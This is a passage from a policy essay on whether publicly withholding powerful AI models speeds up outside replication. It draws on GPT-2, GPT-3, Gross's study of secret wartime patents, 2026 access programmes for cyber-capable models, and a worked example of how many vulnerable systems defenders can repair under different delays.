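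GPT-3, which OpenAI publicly withheld, can be compared with Gopher, which DeepMind at first kept secret. DeepMind had Gopher by about the end of 2020 and announced it a year later. During that year nobody else published a model as good as either one, even though GPT-3 was famous and EleutherAI was working hard to copy it. For at least a year, then, publicly withholding a model this expensive had the same result as keeping it secret.

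The absence of a public copy of Pluribus, Facebook's poker program, is weak evidence that nobody replicated it, because anyone who rebuilt it to cheat at online poker would have kept it secret.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

These cases are too few to average, and the models differ in cost and fame. The best large-sample evidence on whether secrecy slows later work comes from American patents in the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 those who disobeyed risked two years in prison. By June 1945 the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, on inventions including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all the remaining orders, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

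*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this mass cancellation to study how secrecy affected later inventions. Gross could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had chosen the most important applications to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year.

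Gross instead compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. On average, secrecy delayed the patent by about two and a half years for applications from 1940 and by almost nothing for those from 1945. Gross measured follow-on work by counting citations in later patents, up to 1979. He compared each year's secret patents with ordinary patents from the same field and year, then checked whether the secret patents did better on this measure as secrecy got shorter.

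Among companies and inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable ordinary patents to receive any citation. For patents from 1945, the difference was 13 to 15 points more favourable to the secret ones. After adjustment, the secret patents from 1945 also received about 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940. Patents from the office's contractors showed no such effect, possibly because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted firms.

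Gross found little sign that officials had become choosier during the war, which would also have made the later secret patents look better. Secrecy didn't change how often companies cited their own inventions, which they already knew about, and the whole effect came from citations by others. Patents that officials had considered keeping secret but left open showed no similar pattern.

The orders also kept the inventions hidden. Gross looked for technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, and found that their use in other patents and in books jumped only in 1945. Du Pont's product catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, compared with about 10% of other new terms. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The loss of citations was also temporary. It came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original,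 and later patents cited long-secret and briefly secret inventions about equally. Gross describes a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which the field recovered.

This is strong evidence that secrecy is not always futile. Other inventors did not simply make up for the missing work, even though many were working on the same wartime problems. The evidence also counts against perversity, since longer secrecy went with less follow-on work, and that work later recovered but did not pull ahead.

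Gross's study is much weaker evidence about AI. A citation shows that a later invention was related to an earlier one, not that it was a copy, and the study misses some early follow-on work because patents listed citations only from 1947. The orders also had the force of law, whereas no law prevented Gokaslan and Cohen from publishing. Most importantly, outsiders did not know which inventions the government was hiding, so Gross measured the effects of silent withholding. His results can't show whether announcing a refusal would have provoked anyone.

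### A study that could settle it

A comparable study of AI would have to include models that outsiders never hear about. Developers could register every large model confidentially when they finish training it, perhaps with a government body such as AISI. They would record its cost and test scores, and later add what they announced and released. Researchers could then look for when anybody first published weights that did as well on the same tests.

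They would also need to ask other developers regularly and in confidence what they were building and when they had started. These dates would be more reliable than motives people recall afterwards. A project that began before an announcement can't have been a reaction to it, although the announcement may have sped it up.

Ideally, developers of models with little potential for harm would choose at random between saying nothing for six months, announcing the results while refusing to release the weights, and announcing the results with a release date six months away. If copies appeared sooner after an open-ended refusal than after silence, that would be acceleration. If they also appeared sooner than after an announcement with a release date, the way the developer refused would be partly responsible. Following the same developers' next models would test perversity, provided that a fourth group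 of models was released immediately for comparison.

Such an experiment would need far more models than anyone is likely to offer. Suppose the time before a copy appears has a standard deviation of six months, and refusing brings copies forward by three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6/3)², or about 63 models in each group, and almost 190 across the three main groups. Developers would also offer only harmless models, most of which few people would bother to copy.

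Gross's method is more practical because it relies on delays that happen for unrelated reasons. A chip shortage or a slow government review might hold up one model for two months and a similar one for eight, and researchers could compare how much replication each attracted. Forecasts could also help. Before each announcement, forecasters would use the parity lag to predict when open models would reach various scores. If open models reached those scores earlier than predicted more often after public refusals than after silent ones, the public refusals probably contributed. This comparison would require developers to eventually disclose when they finished the models they had silently withheld, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

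## What makes a counter-reaction stronger or weaker?

Nobody has run a study like that, so a developer deciding whether to withhold a model has to judge from past cases. Those cases suggest that a developer or regulator can make a public copy less likely by reducing the number of groups able to build one, or by making each group less willing to build and publish it.

The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse gives a rough comparison between persuasion and high building costs. If ten groups could copy a model and each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance of at least one public copy is about 65%. If persuasion halves each group's chance, this falls to 40%. If the developer persuades nobody but only three groups can afford to build the model, it falls to 27%.

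### Cost and secrecy about the method

The evidence is strongest that a counter-reaction is weaker when a model costs more to copy. The public waited six months for a copy of GPT-2 and about two years for an open model of GPT-3's size, even though GPT-3 was more famous. Leahy, who worked on copying both, described the work on GPT-2 to Shevlane as "plug the parts together". GPT-3 was too big for one machine, and he could not have copied it alone.

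Even insiders can misjudge how long a compute moat will last. Cameron, at OpenAI, called the one around GPT-3 "tiny" and gave it "a year, at best". DeepMind matched GPT-3 within seven months, but most developers that built comparable models kept them private or sold access. Two of the sellers, AI21 and Cohere, had rules for users very similar to OpenAI's. A compute moat therefore restricts access even without a monopoly, as long as the few companies that can afford such a model adopt similar policies. Selling access also makes money, so restricting a model this way costs a company little.

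A developer can't make its model more expensive to copy, but cloud companies can decline to support the copying. Jack Clark, by then OpenAI's former head of policy, complained in 2021 that Google was publishing principles for responsible AI while sponsoring copies of GPT-3. A regulator who wanted to slow copying would probably achieve more by asking cloud companies what they sponsor than by asking students not to copy models.

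Hiding the method slows replication most when the method is what other groups lack. Robin, of OpenAI's policy team, contrasted GPT-3, which was built much like GPT-2, with DeepMind's AlphaFold, which relied more on "algorithmic secret sauce". Later events fit this contrast. The pseudocode for AlphaFold 3 was enough for a group at MIT to replicate the model, whereas Cottier estimated that lacking GPT-3's training code delayed Meta by only two weeks. But hiding the method can also add to the anger, because researchers who can't check a published result have a legitimate complaint.

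### Turning away the people who could build a copy

In 2019, OpenAI gave larger versions of GPT-2 to four research groups: the Cornell and Middlebury teams, a University of Oregon group studying bias, and a University of Texas at Austin group studying detection. Shevlane argues that this programme was too narrow and that this weakened the restriction. The researchers who most want to study a new language model tend to know how to build one, so if the developer turns them away, they have a reason and the skill to make a substitute.

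His best evidence comes from Zellers, Grover's lead author. Zellers recalled that OpenAI had offered his colleagues only a demonstration of the second or third largest model, without the weights or any way to change how the program chose its words. The program picked only from the words that GPT-2 rated most likely to come next. Text without surprising words is easy to detect, and the team wanted to study forgeries that were harder to catch. When they realised that they couldn't do this with the demonstration, Zellers said, "we kind of just did everything ourselves". Gokaslan and Cohen had also wanted to study GPT-2 and had not got access.

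This is convincing for Grover but less so for the other copies. Gokaslan and Cohen also wanted a public model that researchers could compare with later ones, which private access would not have given them. The secrecy itself attracted Leahy. But Gokaslan and Cohen built their copy with Grover's training code. If OpenAI had given Zellers's team what it needed, the team might never have written that code, and the first public copy might have come much later.

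Wider access would also have helped OpenAI judge the risk, because far more people could have studied the model outside the company than inside it. In April 2019, one of Cameron's colleagues alarmed him by pointing out that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions.

Sharing a model with selected recipients risks a leak. Zellers's light checks on applicants for the largest Grover model would not have stopped a determined impostor. LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. Meta had earlier given its largest OPT model to 668 organisations. If each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 49%.

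A developer can avoid most of this danger by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting researchers do more with the model there. OpenAI could have let Zellers's team change how GPT-2 chose its words without sending them the weights. Like any structured access, this would not satisfy someone who needs the weights themselves.

Some people need only a model's results, not access to the model. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects on its own machines and tells the maintainers what it finds. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic says exactly which model it uses. The service meets the needs of a maintainer who wants to repair code, but it is useless to a researcher who wants to study the model.

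### How recent programmes choose people

| Programme | How it selects people | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 weights, from November 2024 | DeepMind approves non-commercial users | Weights that they may not retrain |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, from February 2026 | OpenAI checks identities and applies stated criteria | Fewer refusals, and a special model for the highest levels |
| Project Glasswing, from April 2026 | Anthropic picks organisations whose software matters most | Mythos Preview, for security work only |
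| Government approval, June 2026 | US officials approve customers | GPT-5.6 Sol, before its general release |

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI took a different approach in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), opening its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it was practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This reads like a criticism of Glasswing, though OpenAI did not name it. But OpenAI was offering versions of GPT-5.4, which was probably less dangerous than Mythos Preview, and at first it gave the most permissive version only to vetted companies, organisations and researchers.

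Anthropic chose its partners by how much harm an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible for protecting the public but does little to prevent copying, because the people who maintain important software are not necessarily those who could build a substitute. AISLE and Vidoc, two security companies with no stated place in the programme, responded to the announcement by testing other models.

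People who were left out objected. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, noted that Glasswing seemed to exclude makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Anthropic added power and water organisations in June. Liverton Security reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said many critical projects were missing from the first group.

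People who already have a substitute for a withheld model don't need to build one. When the US government cut off Anthropic's newest models in June, more than 100 security experts protested. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that the experts called the models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said many of their group regularly used other models, including open-source ones. AISLE's search tool is the clearest alternative to come from an outsider, and it too runs on existing models. By contrast, the drug companies that paid for OpenFold3 had no substitute they were free to retrain, and they had the money to commission one.

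Letting the government select who gets access has also caused complaints. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing to join a "trusted partner" programme that outsiders did not understand. People who miss out can work towards qualifying if the criteria are clear, but if the criteria are secret, they can only lobby or look for another model.

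### End dates, announcements and trust

People seem more willing to wait for a withheld model if there is a set release date and the release will give them what they want. Hugging Face held back its large copy of GPT-2 partly because it expected OpenAI to release the original soon. DeepMind's promise to release AlphaFold 3 within six months did not stop other groups from copying it, because the promised version was for academic use only.

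When nobody can predict how long the danger will last, a developer could promise to publish once a condition is met instead of on a set date. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. Once everyone else has also moved, the weaknesses the two companies' models found will matter much less. The companies could promise to publish the details then, but they have not.

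It is much less clear whether a gentler announcement reduces copying. Google announced Meena in mild terms, and Facebook still published a rival three months later. But the wording of an announcement can affect governments. David Sacks, who co-leads the US president's council of technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and ten days later his administration restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's warning was not the only cause, but a developer that warns about the dangers of its model may lose some control over its releases.

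Confusion can be as harmful as alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets in December. The government issued its warning three days before the companies explained where it came from. A joint explanation on the first day would probably have reduced speculation.

Other developers can cooperate with a decision to withhold a model even if they don't believe the stated reason, as AI21 did with GPT-2. They seem to show less restraint when the reason is commercial, as with AlphaFold 3 and o1.

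Outside confirmation that a model is dangerous helps weaken the counter-reaction, because a company gains from making its models sound powerful. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the discovery was new and valid. His agency had heard about it from the NSA, but he was not selling a model. The UK's AISI provided similar confirmation for Mythos Preview by testing it. In September, however, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. Without such tests, other researchers have to take a developer's word for the danger, and many did not believe OpenAI in 2019.

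### Can developers agree beforehand?

OpenAI had already withheld GPT-2 when it held a dinner with the Partnership on AI in 2019, and the guests reached no agreement. After two more years of meetings, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. It recommended that researchers report their work's purpose, likely consequences and computing use, and discuss harms as a normal part of research. It also recommended that research leaders review consequences earlier and praise people who point out problems.

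The last two recommendations were for conferences and journals. Reviewers should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and a separate panel of experts from several fields should assess risky papers. The panel could remove details, stage the release or limit the code to vetted people. The Partnership warned against judging papers only by the risks their authors admit, because authors would then hide them. It also acknowledged that outsiders struggle to tell real concern from a wish to protect valuable technology.

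These are reasonable proposals for academic papers, but they don't bind a company that announces a model on its own website. The Partnership recognised that researchers sometimes bypass peer review and that AI had no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. It suggested exploring an advisory board like the one that handled the bird flu papers.

In 2026 the largest developers acted together, mostly on defence. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The joint statement on encryption went further, because two rivals were withholding the same kind of finding. But it covers only discoveries they had already made and sets no rule for the next model. Agreement was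 also relatively easy, since neither company was giving up a product and the government was closely involved.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's release policies have converged. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic had done much the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company can sell most of a model this way while restricting the part that worries people, so the arrangement may last longer than an agreement that costs its members money.

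### The case for saying nothing

When a developer keeps a model secret, other people have nothing to resent and no scores to aim for. The wartime patents are the best evidence that such secrecy can delay later work.

But secrets of this kind are hard to keep. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes clues that appeared before Anthropic published its results, including vague posts by employees and researchers who said they had seen the findings. Such rumours attract attention but contain too little detail for defenders to know what to repair.

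Silence also prevents outsiders from correcting a mistake. Other laboratories discovered that the Californian scientists had overestimated the danger of their botulinum toxin, and they couldn't have done so without knowing about the toxin. A developer also can't set a publication norm in secret, and setting one was among OpenAI's aims with GPT-2.

A developer can compromise by privately telling governments and the makers of affected software about weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI did this for months with the encryption weaknesses. The government eventually warned the public because so many operators had to replace their systems. Private disclosure therefore works best when few people need to act.

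### Six months or three

An expected counter-reaction shortens the useful delay, which makes withholding a model less valuable. Release is the better choice only if the downsides of withholding outweigh the benefits of the remaining delay.

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at hacking, and 1,000 important systems are vulnerable to it. If the developer withholds the model and nobody reacts, attackers will get a comparable model in six months. If it announces that it won't release the model, it expects to provoke others into publishing a comparable one in three months. Meanwhile, selected defenders use the original model to repair 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. These numbers are invented, but the time scale is realistic. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and IAPS thought China could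 reach that level by November or sooner.

| When attackers get such a model | Systems still vulnerable | Systems repaired in time |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, because the developer releases it | 1,000 | 0 |
| After three months | 512 | 488 |
| After six months | 262 | 738 |

The counter-reaction halves the delay from six months to three but reduces the benefit by only a third, because defenders repair the most systems in the early months. Withholding also harms customers and researchers, who go without the model. If each month of this harm is as bad as leaving 50 systems vulnerable, the net benefit is 438 systems for six months and 338 for three, so the developer should withhold the model with or without the counter-reaction. If each month is as bad as leaving 250 systems vulnerable, the developer should release the model either way.

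The counter-reaction matters more when repairs are slow to start. If software makers need four months to prepare the first repairs, a three-month delay protects no systems, while a six-month delay leaves two months for repairs and protects 360. If the counter-reaction means only 50 systems are lost for each month of delay, the six-month delay is still just worthwhile, but the three-month delay does more harm than good. Slow repairs are a concern for factories and power stations. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running such equipment installed repairs at least once a month.

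An announcement that brings in more defenders can be better than silence, even if it halves the six-month delay. If the developer says nothing and has to find and report the flaws by itself, and only 5% of the remaining systems get repaired each month, about 735 will still be vulnerable after six months. With the extra defenders, 512 would be vulnerable after three months. If three months is too short, the developer can try to lengthen the delay by giving access to the researchers most likely to build a copy, or it can release the model with its hacking skills blocked.
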